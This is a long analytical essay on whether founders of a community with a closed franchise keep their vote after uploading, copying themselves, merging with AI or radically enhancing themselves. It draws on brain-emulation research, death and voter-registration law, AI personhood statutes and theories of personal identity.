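# Whether founders who upload, copy or radically enhance themselves keep their vote

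## What a closed franchise assumes about its members

The franchise is the right to vote in a political community. Most communities gain and lose voters as children come of age, immigrants naturalise and old voters die. A closed franchise permanently limits the vote to the community's founders, meaning the people who held the vote when the franchise closed.

They can write the closure in two ways. The biology rule gives the vote only to biological humans, so a founder votes for as long as he or she remains a living human organism. The roster rule gives the vote only to the individuals on a fixed list, whatever their bodies or brains consist of. An official who applies the biology rule has to establish what a claimant is. Under the roster rule the official has to establish who the claimant is. Among ordinary people these checks pick out the same voters, and a charter could use either wording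 without anybody noticing a difference. They come apart once a founder can turn into something other than an ordinary human, or can exist more than once. (A looser biology rule might also enrol the founders' human descendants. That would keep machines out, but the electorate would still be open to newcomers.)

### Why a community would close its vote

The main motive for closing the franchise is fear that digital minds could copy themselves into a majority. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. If some software has a mind, its population could grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle the new majority to political control, including control over property rights and welfare payments. Suppose a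 community of 1,000 voters admits one digital mind, and it and all its copies each make one copy a day. After ten days there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, enough to outvote the original 1,000.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative theses, proposes that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, "we must either modify one-person ..." A closed franchise is a blunt way of modifying it, since newcomers get no vote and founders keep one each. The community then does not need to regulate the making of minds to limit outsiders' effect on elections.

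These blunt rules also raise a moral problem. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. The biology rule is hard to reconcile with this principle because it sorts beings by material, and so is the roster rule, because it separates otherwise similar beings by their date of arrival. Bostrom and Shulman do allow that equal status need not mean equal treatment in every respect. For example, a state might limit the political power of copies that came from illegal mass replication. That exception would cover large numbers of identical voters, but it gives much less support to excluding a single digital newcomer who threatens nobody's majority. Shulman and Bostrom also warn anyone tempted by a special privilege for humans to consider first how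 similar positions have been used to justify oppression.

A closed franchise is therefore easiest to defend as a safeguard against manufactured majorities. The defence fails if the founders can manufacture one themselves.

### Four assumptions and a community of 1,000

Both closure rules share assumptions with ordinary electoral law, which rarely has to state them. One is that each person has one body, so officials can count voters by counting bodies. Another is that nobody has a duplicate. If both hold, each name on the list has one living claimant, or none after a death, and there can never be more votes than names.

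People also change slowly. A founder may disagree at seventy with nearly everything she believed at thirty, but her views changed in small steps and at about the same pace as her neighbours' did, so no one asks whether she is still the person who signed the charter.

Finally, founders die, so even a community that closes its franchise "for good" must eventually reopen it or run out of voters. If 2% of the remaining founders die each year, a group of 1,000 shrinks to about 364 after fifty years and about 133 after a century. If founders no longer died, the closure would be permanent, and so would any advantage it gave them.

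A hypothetical community shows how these assumptions fail. One thousand adults found a settlement, adopt a charter and close the franchise on the same day. Each has one vote, and an ordinary motion passes with 501 votes. The charter has two versions, which are identical except that one contains the biology rule and the other the roster rule. Some years later, four of the founders change.

**Alma uploads.** An upload, also called an emulation or "em", is a computer-run mind made by scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail to reproduce how it works. Alma's is a destructive upload, meaning the scan destroys her brain. It leaves a dead body and a running mind that remembers signing the charter and wants to vote. Neither counting bodies nor checking for a death certificate can settle whether Alma still has a vote.

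**Boris copies himself.** He uploads as Alma did and then starts nine copies of the uploaded mind. A copy is a running mind that begins with another's memories and character and then lives separately. Ten minds now remember being Boris, but the list has only one line for him. Philosophers call this fission, where one person becomes two or more successors, each continuous with the original. In fusion, the reverse, two or more persons or copies become one, which leaves a single claimant for several names.

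Carla merges with an AI system. She starts with an implant that supports her memory, then lets the system draft her opinions on public questions, and after some years most of her political reasoning runs in the artificial part. She has one body and no duplicates, but it has become unclear how much of the voter is Carla.

David enhances himself radically. His brain stays biological and he is never copied, but treatments stop his ageing and raise his memory and intelligence far beyond the human range. He may come to differ more from the man who signed the charter than that man differed from the other founders, and he could still be voting in three hundred years.

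The cases overlap, because an upload can also change fast. Computer hardware can run much faster than nerve cells, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, Alma would experience forty years in about fifteen days. She could come to the settlement's next monthly meeting with decades of experience that none of her neighbours had witnessed.

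A ban on new admissions settles none of these cases, because each claimant says that he or she is already a member.

### How the question arose

The economist Robin Hanson did much of the early work on a society of ems, which he drew together in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He wrote mainly about what happens to wages, work and population when employers can copy a worker. According to a summary by a reader of the web forum LessWrong, he expected a small group of people to have lots of copies. This matters for politics because many voters in an electorate that grew out of such an economy would be copies of the same few people.

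That reader was answering *Ideas wanted*, a 2013 post on the forum in which Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, asked what should become of democracy when one person can exist many times over. Armstrong listed features people attribute to democracy, including legitimacy, an equal vote for each person and rulers whose interests match those of the ruled, and asked which could and should survive.

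The replies are forum comments, most of them a few lines long, but several raise points that recur in the later discussion. One reader thought that giving every running copy a vote would force the state to license copying. The reader expected this to produce either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without the vote or an illegal underworld of copies that the government brutally represses. This is a serious objection to the "regulate such creation" half of the dilemma, and it helps explain why a community might prefer to change the voting rules. Another reader suggested something close to a closed franchise, which would keep the votes that exist today and let anyone who makes a copy or has a child share out an existing vote instead of adding one. A third asked whether an em running at ten times human speed should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year term would last forty years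 for that em.

In the most careful early treatment of the question, Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would accept if humans could reproduce the way digital minds can. If anyone could pour garden debris into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes, they argue, societies would soon restrict reproduction to keep their welfare systems from going bankrupt. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, societies would amend their constitutions to stop the richest and most willing copiers from deciding elections, perhaps by making copies share their creator's vote. Rules that people would accept for themselves in those circumstances may be acceptable for digital minds too. The comparison works well for Boris, a human who copies himself, but is less useful for Carla and David, who create no extra voters.

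The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel came to the subject through moral rights. In 2015 and 2020, he and Mara Garza published papers on what people would owe to artificial minds. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey report by Caviola and Saad (2025), cites both papers in discussing the worry that people might wrong such minds by using them as mere tools. Schwitzgebel has continued to write on the subject, and his examples include voters who duplicate themselves.

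### How near the technology is

Nobody has uploaded a human being. As of December 2026 nobody has uploaded a fly either, although one company announced that it had.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of the behaviour at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. A settlement with a roster rule would have to consider this difference, since a good imitation of a dead founder could also ask for a ballot.

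To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity while it is alive, map its wiring, and build a working model from both. To map the wiring at the level of single connections, they fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each one. A human upload made with present methods would therefore be destructive, like Alma's. An upload that left the original alive to dispute the vote would need a way to scan a living brain at this resolution, which does not yet exist.

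The largest whole-brain map so far is of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* notes that work on fish and mice continues. Mammal brains have been mapped only in tiny pieces. As of September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed mouse sample was a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The human sample was about the same size, roughly 0.00007% of a brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its approximately 16,000 cells. Storing the images for one whole human brain would take at least 2 zettabytes (2 trillion gigabytes). Researchers have run simulations approaching the human brain in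 scale, but with simplified neurons and without any actual person's wiring.

In March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly" in a post that *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes and disputes. The company's model connects 139,255 simulated neurons to a fly body in a physics engine, and the body walks and grooms itself. Each neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the model has no mechanism for changing its own connections, so it cannot form a memory. A founder uploaded with the same limitation could not follow a debate from one session to the next.

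A deeper problem with judging such models by their behaviour is that lifelike walking is poor evidence of a faithful brain. *The digital sphinx*, a preprint that appeared about two weeks after Eon's announcement, shows this by using the wiring of a nematode worm to drive the body of a digital fly, as reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The researchers put a trainable network between the worm's "brain" and the fly's limbs and trained it until the body walked. One reviewer took the preprint's main purpose to be a rebuttal of Eon, though it does not prove that Eon's fly walks for the same reason. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Carboncopies asks the field to settle its criteria for success before anyone announces another upload. After the male fly map set off a wave of online demonstrations in September, the neuroscientist Patrick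 Mineault looked into those whose source he could find. He concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and that a fly that seemed to play a video game had overtrained on a single track.

Scientists at Stanford plan to collect data for five years and train a "digital twin" of the human brain on them. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the twin's usefulness and feasibility. Unless such a model also reproduced the brain's internal causes, it would count as a simulation.

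Forecasts of digital minds are less cautious than the state of brain mapping might suggest, mainly because most of the people making them expect such minds to be created in other ways. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, most of them specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy, cognitive science or forecasting. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median participant gave a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously. For 2040, the median was 50.5% among digital-minds researchers and 15% among professional forecasters, although there were only seven forecasters.

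Participants rated brain simulations as the kind of system most likely to be able to have experiences in principle, with a median probability of 88%. But they gave a median chance of only 15% that the first digital minds would be brain simulations, against 50% for machine-learning systems. Some added that AI could help brain emulation arrive sooner. If machine-learning systems do come first, a community may well close its franchise to artificial newcomers years before any founder can upload, and fix the wording of its charter while Alma's case still looks remote.

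Caviola and Saad also considered giving their participants a criterion for telling one digital mind from another, but left it out, partly because they could not find a suitable one. The settlement's officials would need such a criterion as soon as Boris's ten copies came to vote.

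## What happens to the vote when a founder uploads

Alma's upload remembers signing the charter and asks to cast Alma's vote. Whether the upload can vote depends on which version of the charter applies and on how the upload was made. Surgeons could in principle destroy a founder's brain as they scan it, replace its neurons one at a time with devices, or scan it and leave the founder unharmed. Current law on death would also affect the result, probably before any official consulted the charter.

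### A scan that destroys the brain

Under the biology rule, Alma has lost her vote because the founders gave the vote to living human organisms and her body is dead. This is so even though the upload can recall who sat beside her at the founding meeting and holds every opinion she held that morning. The rule fails to settle the case only if the upload later moves into a new biological body, such as one grown from Alma's own cells. The claimant would then be a living human again, but the rule has no test for whether this human is a founder or a newcomer, so officials would have to decide.

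The roster rule keeps Alma's name on the list, and officials must decide whether the upload is Alma. Bostrom and Shulman propose that a person can survive through emulation, much as someone survives a coma and then regains consciousness. A founder who wakes after a year in a coma is still on the list, so on this view the upload votes as Alma. The comparison works well for memory and character, which return after a gap in both cases, but less well for the body, because a coma patient wakes with the same brain and the upload has no part of Alma's. Theories of personal identity differ on whether that matters, and a charter that only lists names does not specify which theory to apply.

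Current methods of mapping a brain start after death, so in practice a doctor would have certified Alma dead before the upload ran. Most American states define death by the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model statute, or by something close to it. Under the act, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped, and Alma meets both criteria.

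Alma's lawyer might argue that her brain's functions stopped only for a while and then resumed on a computer. That is a strained reading, because the statute concerns the functions of a brain, and Alma's brain is in slices. British wording would help the lawyer more. Britain has no statutory definition of death, and the medical colleges' 2008 code of practice describes it as the irreversible loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. A conscious upload has arguably lost only the capacity to breathe. But doctors apply the code by testing the reflexes and breathing of the patient's body.

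The certificate then starts a clerical process. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires American states to make a reasonable effort to remove dead voters from their rolls, and the Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires them to check their computerised lists against state death records. Election staff match names, dates of birth and other details, then cancel the registration without checking whether a mind has survived. The 1993 act bars most large-scale removals in the ninety days before a federal election but makes an exception for deaths. If the settlement used the same process, its clerks would remove Alma from the roll under either version of the charter, and the upload would have to apply for reinstatement.

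People who were alive in the ordinary sense have found death records hard to reverse. Lal Bihari, a farmer from Azamgarh district in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, applied for a bank loan in the 1970s and learned that official records listed him as dead. By his account, an uncle had bribed an official in order to take Bihari's share of the family's land. Bihari spent almost two decades trying to get the entry corrected. He added *Mritak*, meaning "deceased", to his name, founded an association for others in the same position, claimed a widow's compensation for his wife, and stood for parliament against Rajiv Gandhi in 1989. Officials corrected the record in 1994.

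Donald Miller of Ohio had less success. A court declared him dead in 1994, eight years after he disappeared, and in 2013 he asked a probate judge to reverse the ruling. The judge could see that he was alive but refused, because Ohio law allowed only three years to undo such a ruling. Clerical errors also cause living people to be recorded as dead. The US Social Security Administration receives about three million death reports a year and has said that less than a third of one percent need correcting, which could still mean several thousand living people.

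All these people could produce a living body, the usual evidence in a correction procedure, but Alma's upload cannot. It accepts that the body died but argues that the voter survived. No registrar has a form for that claim, so the upload would have to persuade a court or the founders' own assembly. A time limit like Ohio's would be a particular problem if technicians stored the scan for decades before first running it.

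### Laws that deny personhood to AI

The upload would face a further obstacle in some American states, where legislators have acted to preempt claims that AI systems are persons. The most prominent example in Ehrett (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, is Ohio's House Bill 469, which states, "No AI system shall be granted the status of person". The bill defines AI to include software, machines and systems that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning or problem solving, and that produce output by computational methods.

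On a plain reading, Alma's upload fits this definition because it is software that learns and works by computation. Her lawyer could argue that the word "simulate" doesn't cover an emulation, which is more than a simulation. A court that took the word in its everyday sense would probably not be persuaded.

Idaho and Utah have already passed laws of this kind. Idaho's 2022 law is a single sentence that denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. It doesn't define "artificial intelligence", which helps the upload a little, because people normally use the term for systems that engineers designed or trained, whereas Alma's mind developed through an ordinary childhood and engineers only transferred it. The ban on personhood for inanimate objects could still cover the computer her mind runs on.

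The Ohio bill and the Idaho law both forbid anyone to *grant* personhood. Alma's upload could argue that it is not seeking a grant, because it has been a person since birth and wants only to go on being treated as one. Utah's 2024 law closes this gap by forbidding public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence. If the upload counts as artificial intelligence, the argument from continuity fails in Utah.

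The Ohio bill also provides that no AI system shall "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits". This clause would hurt an upload more than a chatbot, because Alma's best case for reinstatement is that the same conscious person is still there. Even if the upload described the founding meeting in detail, a judge applying the bill would have to treat it as lacking self-awareness.

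Where no such law applies, an upload has better arguments than earlier nonhuman claimants had. Ehrett recounts the *Lavery* cases of the mid-2010s, in which the Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to release two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, as persons unlawfully detained. Its lawyers cited the animals' self-awareness, communication and planning. An appellate court refused, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions, and that laws refer to "humans or individuals in a human community". The upload of an adult citizen can keep a contract, pay taxes and understand a criminal charge, and it remembers a life in a human community.

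Ehrett wants courts and legislators to reaffirm the priority of "embodied human beings" as the bearers of rights. Ehrett also argues that any coherent policy must first decide whether AI systems are more like tools or more like animals, and prefers tools. Neither category suits an entity that was recently a registered voter, and the phrase "embodied human beings" combines being human with having a body, which an upload would separate.

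Legal personhood alone would not restore Alma's vote. Ehrett notes that American law already treats business corporations as persons and gives them broad speech rights, but does not let them vote. To vote, an upload therefore needs to be recognized both as a legal person and as a member of the electorate.

### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

Suppose instead that Alma's surgeons replace her neurons with electronic devices over ten years. Each device receives the same signals as the neuron it replaces and sends the signals that neuron would have sent, so her memory and behaviour do not change. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the surgeons would have to replace about 270 a second. At the end, her body is alive and her mind runs entirely on hardware. No such device exists. The example matters mainly because it removes the sudden change that the law of death depends on.

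The roster rule is easy to apply at first. Alma stays on the list by default, because no second claimant appears, no doctor signs a death certificate and no clerk has a reason to touch her registration. But the surgeons could have done the same ten years of work in a year, an afternoon or a second, and the one-second version hardly differs from a destructive upload that ends up inside the same skull. If officials would keep Alma registered after the ten-year procedure but not after the one-second one, they have to explain why speed matters. If they would keep her registered after either, they have accepted much of the case for letting a destructive upload keep the vote, and the only difference they can still point to is that Alma's body is alive.

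The biology rule needs a point at which Alma stops being biological, and every possible point looks arbitrary. If founders lose the vote when they get their first device, repairing the damage from a small stroke would be enough to lose it. If they lose it when their last neuron is gone, a founder with one living neuron out of 86 billion can still vote. If they lose it at the halfway point, Alma loses her vote in less than four thousandths of a second, with no change in what she thinks or does.

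Counting neurons would also measure the wrong thing. About 69 billion of them, or 80%, are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. The cerebral cortex, on which language and deliberate reasoning depend, has about 16 billion, or 19%. If the limit were half of all neurons, a founder who replaced only the cerebellum would lose the vote, while one who replaced the entire cortex would keep it. Officials could weight the count by what each region does, but they would then need a theory of which mental functions make someone a human voter, and the biology rule was attractive because it didn't require one.

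It is more natural to apply the rule to the whole organism, regardless of the proportions. Alma's heart beats and her lungs work, so she is a living human with an unusual prosthesis. The law of death offers some support for this reading, since a patient with an artificial heart is not considered dead while the blood circulates. By analogy, devices that carry on the brain's functions keep Alma alive. The biology rule would then give a vote to a woman with no living neurons and refuse one to an upload with the same mind, because only the woman has a living body. This result would surprise many founders who voted for the rule.

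A defender might reply that Alma's consciousness ends at some point during the ten years and that the line should be drawn there. The philosopher David Chalmers examined this possibility in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). If experience faded gradually, Alma would at some stage be barely conscious yet sincerely report vivid colours and sharp pains, even though her reasoning was sound. If experience stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Chalmers found both outcomes implausible and concluded that experience would continue unchanged.

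John Searle took the opposite possibility seriously in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He imagined a patient whose awareness shrinks as silicon chips replace his brain, and who hears his own voice answer the doctors' questions but cannot control it. That patient's ballots would keep arriving after his consciousness had ended. Bostrom and Shulman cite Chalmers's work to support their own view and name an earlier paper by Searle among those they reject. Neither Chalmers's view nor Searle's helps an official. If Chalmers is right, there is no point at which consciousness ends. If Searle is right, there may be one, but Alma's behaviour would never reveal it.

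Arbitrary lines are common in electoral law, and most of them do little harm. People don't suddenly acquire political judgement on their eighteenth birthday. The voting age is still tolerable because everyone passes it at the same age, no one can choose when, and a seventeen-year-old who deserves the vote gets it within a year. A cut-off for neural replacement, such as 50%, has none of these features. Founders could stop at 49.9%, officials would have to examine their brains to check, and a founder who exceeded the limit would lose the vote permanently.

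### A scan that leaves the original alive

If technicians could scan a living brain without damaging it, the biology rule would work as its drafters hoped while Alma was alive. Alma, not her upload, would vote, and clerks would have nothing new to check. The difficulty would come when she died, because her vote would disappear even though her upload would remember winning it and might have lived as Alma for thirty years.

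Under the roster rule, the original and the upload both claim the same line on the list. The original has the stronger legal claim, since no one has certified her dead and nothing about her has changed. Whether the upload should have any share of the vote depends on how votes should be divided among copies. An earlier problem is that the roster rule can hardly treat this upload differently from one made by a destructive scan without an odd result. Both come from the same kind of scan, run on the same software and remember the same life. If officials accept the upload only when the scan kills the original, the upload's right to vote depends on what happened to another body after the data had left it.

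The comparison with a coma also fails here. It made sense to describe the destructive upload as Alma waking up, but in this case she has been awake and active the whole time.

If the founders still adopt a rule that an upload takes over the vote when the original dies, an ageing founder who wants to vote for centuries has a reason to choose an upload procedure that kills the original. Otherwise, the original might survive for decades, giving officials time to conclude that the upload has become someone else. The founders could avoid that incentive by always ending the vote when the original dies. But that would have much the same result as the biology rule, and they would have to explain why a roster of persons should depend on the survival of organisms.

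The most common use of harmless scanning would probably be as a backup. Alma has a scan made every few years. When she dies in an accident, her family starts an upload from the latest scan, which is three years old. The upload remembers the founding but not the debates of the last three years or how Alma voted in them. This memory gap alone cannot disqualify it, because a founder who lost three years of memory to a head injury would keep her vote. But unlike that founder, the upload never lived through those years, and the Alma who did is dead. Under the roster rule, officials have no way to weigh these facts.

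### Whether a test of material can be fair

The biology rule gives the clearest answers in most of these cases, but is it defensible? Bostrom and Shulman claim that beings alike in function and experience have equal moral status. They split this claim into Substrate Non-Discrimination, which covers what the beings are made of, and Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, which covers how they came into existence.

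Applying the substrate principle means comparing Alma an hour before a destructive scan with her upload an hour after it. If the upload is faithful, the two have the same functionality. Whether they have the same experience depends on what Bostrom and Shulman call the substrate-independence thesis. It holds that a system with the right computational structures and processes can be conscious whether it consists of nerve cells or silicon. They accept the thesis and infer that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. If they are right, Alma loses her vote under the biology rule even though nothing morally important about her has changed.

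Someone who doubts the thesis can reject the argument at this step. The principle does not protect an upload that has no experiences, and a settlement has no instrument that can detect experiences. This doubt supports caution and looking for evidence about consciousness, but the biology rule would exclude the upload even if the evidence that it was conscious were overwhelming.

Equal moral status also doesn't settle who votes. Children and foreign residents have it, but most countries deny them a vote in national elections. Bostrom and Shulman list several grounds besides illegal mass replication for treating equals differently, and some favour Alma. One is promises, and the founders promised one another a permanent vote. Another is special relationships, and she has decades of shared history with the other founders. A difference in interests could count against her, since she no longer needs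 a hospital, but elderly founders no longer need a school and still vote on its budget.

The objection that does count against letting uploads vote is practical. Bostrom and Shulman observe that minds on different substrates can do different things, and that digital minds may need different rules on reproduction because they are so much easier to copy. This is a sound reason to regulate copying, or to limit the votes of anyone who has copied, but a poor reason to disenfranchise Alma, who has made no copies. Probably the best argument for the biology rule is that a community that could not detect secret copying might decide that excluding every upload was the only rule it could enforce. The strength of that argument depends entirely on how unreliable the available identity checks are.

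Bostrom and Shulman also accept that the principles may need limits if a society is to agree on a workable political framework. But they think the principles' most critical function is to stop digital minds from becoming an abused subordinate caste. Children without a vote grow up, and foreign residents can often naturalise, but an upload under the biology rule could never vote on the settlement's laws it lived under. Excluding one upload is an injustice to that individual, and excluding several hundred would look very much like creating the caste that the principles are meant to prevent.

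The roster rule does better on this test, at least among the founders. Suppose engineers built a mind from scratch that happened to match Alma's upload exactly. By the ontogeny principle, the two would have the same moral status, yet only Alma's upload could claim her place on the roster. The founders can justify that difference because they made their promise to Alma, not to the engineered mind.

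### When too few founders remain

Under the settlement's charter, an ordinary motion needs 501 votes. If 500 of the 1,000 founders upload and the biology rule removes their votes, the rest cannot pass a motion even unanimously. They could not pass a budget, and could not readmit the uploads unless amending the charter took fewer votes than ordinary business. If the threshold is instead a majority of the remaining voters, then after 900 uploads, 51 people can decide for everybody. A charter can prevent both outcomes with an exit rule that ends the founders' control once too few of them remain.

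In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a limited liability company organised by its co-founders, the Founder LLC, will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. A separate trust will elect the majority of the board. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share will lapse once the LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes will be divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

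A founder can be removed from the LLC for quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing. The report does not list incapacity. On those grounds alone, a founder in a long coma would keep her place unless the others could treat her absence as quitting or as cause.

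If founders uploaded, the meaning of "died" would decide both who votes and whether the founders' vote exists at all. Suppose five of the seven founders underwent destructive uploading and nobody replaced them. If the law counted them as dead, two members would be left, and the controlling share would disappear 90 days later, even though seven minds still claimed to be co-founders of the company. Nothing would change if the law counted them as alive.

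The filing also shows that a list of founders can be contentious even when everyone on it is an ordinary human. Ben Mann has been part of Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, and a company spokesperson said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". A footnote in the filing nevertheless excludes him from the LLC by name, according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. The word "founder" did not settle who would share control, so the drafters used names. The main strength of a roster is that it settles who is included on the day the list closes, but it doesn't help with later disputes about whether a claimant is the person named.

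Anthropic's drafters also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, explains that once most of the co-founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. The settlement's charter has no comparable provision, so if so many founders died or uploaded that no motion could pass, no rule would determine who governed next.

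Dina reports that the seven founders may also name successors in a ranked, confidential list, and the early copy that Reuters saw counted successors towards the minimum number. If a successor need not be human, a founder who planned to upload could put the upload first on the list. Nobody would then have to decide whether the two were the same person, a question the roster rule cannot settle. The settlement could also let founders name successors, but a founder could then name anyone, including a newly made digital mind, and the franchise would no longer be closed.

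## Which successor is the founder, according to theories of personal identity

If the founders want to admit no new voters, they cannot let each other name successors freely, so whoever keeps the roster must match each claimant to someone who signed the charter. This requires a theory of personal identity, an account of what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at a later time.

Election clerks already rely on theories of personal identity without noticing. A clerk who compares fingerprints assumes that a person goes wherever the body goes, while one who asks a question that only the founder could answer assumes that the person goes wherever the memories go. The two clerks would disagree about Alma's upload, which can answer the question but has no fingerprints.

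Three cases are enough to separate the main theories. The first two, already described, are Alma's destructive upload and the harmless scan that leaves her alive alongside her upload. In the third, a scan destroys Boris's brain, and technicians start two uploads from the data at the same moment. East runs on a server at the east end of the settlement, and West on one at the west end. Boris ended up as ten minds, but two raise the same problem.

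### The fission argument

Identity in this debate means being one and the same thing, which is more than being exactly alike. Two new coins may match in every detail but are still two coins. Identity is also symmetric (if A is B, then B is A) and transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C).

East and West can't both be Boris, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they are not. They run on different machines, by evening only East has read the draft budget, and they may vote on opposite sides of it. Yet the technicians started both from the same data at the same moment, so whatever qualifies East as Boris qualifies West equally. Picking one would be arbitrary, so it seems that neither is Boris.

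This is hard to accept because East would have had a good claim to be the founder if there had been no other successor. *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (Noonan, 2023) describes an older version of the puzzle, in which surgeons transplant the halves of one brain into two heads. If they transplant one half and destroy the other, anyone who ties identity to psychology must agree that the patient survives. If they transplant both halves, the patient apparently ceases to exist, even though more of him has been preserved.

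A few philosophers avoid the problem by holding that East and West are one person in two places. This has the attractive result that Boris keeps exactly one vote, but he could also campaign against himself without knowing it. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made these cases famous, imagined such a person playing tennis against himself without realizing it. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, adds the moral difficulty that hurting one successor to help the other would be no more troubling than accepting a bad Monday for the sake of a good Tuesday. Most theorists therefore look for a different solution.

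### What each theory implies

Eric Olson's *The Human Animal* (1997) is the best-known defence of the biological view, or animalism, which holds that each of us is a human organism and lasts exactly as long as that organism does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains that the organism need not go on thinking, so a founder in a permanent vegetative state is still the founder. On this view, Alma's upload is not Alma, and neither East nor West is Boris. If Alma survives the scan, she is the only Alma. Copying software creates no puzzle because no copy could be the founder. An official who read the roster this way would in effect turn the roster rule into the biology rule.

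The standard objection to the biological view is a thought experiment in which surgeons move a founder's cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports memory and thought, into another body and keep the old body alive. The recipient remembers the founding and has the founder's character. The biological view implies that the vote stays with the unconscious body and that the recipient is wrong to think he is the founder. Most people think the recipient is the founder. David DeGrazia, who defends the biological view, admits that the case is awkward but replies that in the world as we know it, a person's biological life and psychology almost always continue together. That defence is reasonable in hospital ethics, but it fails for a settlement whose members upload, because uploading would separate the two.

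Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues against every theory that ties a person to one body. He imagines that aliens have been replacing each sleeping human every night with a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. On those theories, nobody alive would be more than a day old, and the settlement's 1,000 founders would all have died the night after they signed. Walker expects that people who learned of the aliens would go on raising their children and using their driving licences as before. A reader of gwern's LessWrong summary, *“Personal Identity and Uploading”, by Mark Walker*, gave a good answer. If we learned that the atomic number of our jewellery had always fluctuated, we would conclude that atomic number had never been what made it gold, but it would not follow that atomic number is irrelevant to gold in the actual world. In the same way, people whose bodies had always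 changed overnight would have meant something different by "same person" from the start. Alma's scan departs from the normal course of things, so we can learn less about her from the alien case than Walker supposes.

Psychological theories descend from John Locke, who tied identity to memory. The modern version adds intentions, beliefs and character, and requires only overlapping chains of these, because people forget. In Thomas Reid's example, an old general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten stealing apples as a boy, which the officer still remembered. The general is the same person as the boy because the officer links them. Alma's single upload is continuous with her in this sense, so it is Alma if a scan is an acceptable way to transfer memories. Some theorists would require the original brain.

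Since East and West are both continuous with Boris, defenders add a clause that rules out branching. The encyclopedia's version requires the later person to be *uniquely* continuous with the earlier one, and neither East nor West is. Alma's scan leaves her brain untouched, but once her upload is running, two beings are continuous with the woman who entered the clinic, so on a strict reading of the clause Alma is no longer that woman. Noonan gives a milder version, in which only an *equally good* candidate defeats a claim to identity. Alma then keeps her identity if having the original brain makes her the better candidate, but a theorist who says so is making identity depend partly on the body after all.

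Robert Nozick built that kind of comparison into a theory in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). A later person is identical to an earlier one if he or she is the closest continuer, the candidate who grows most directly out of the earlier person, and is also close enough. Nozick used the example of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers scattered by the Nazis. Suppose that three of its twenty members reach Istanbul, go on meeting, and hear that the rest are dead. They conclude that they are now the Circle. If they later learn that nine others have been meeting in America, then the Americans were the Circle and the Istanbul group was an offshoot. Under this theory, a single upload of Alma is Alma if it is close enough, but if the original Alma survives, she is the founder and her upload is not. East and West tie, so neither is Boris. Walker notes that Nozick's theory could not choose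 among replicas who wake at the same instant. If Boris's first upload kept running while technicians made the other nine, it might count as Boris because it would have the longest unbroken history. If they paused it and started all ten from the saved state, nothing would distinguish it from the others.

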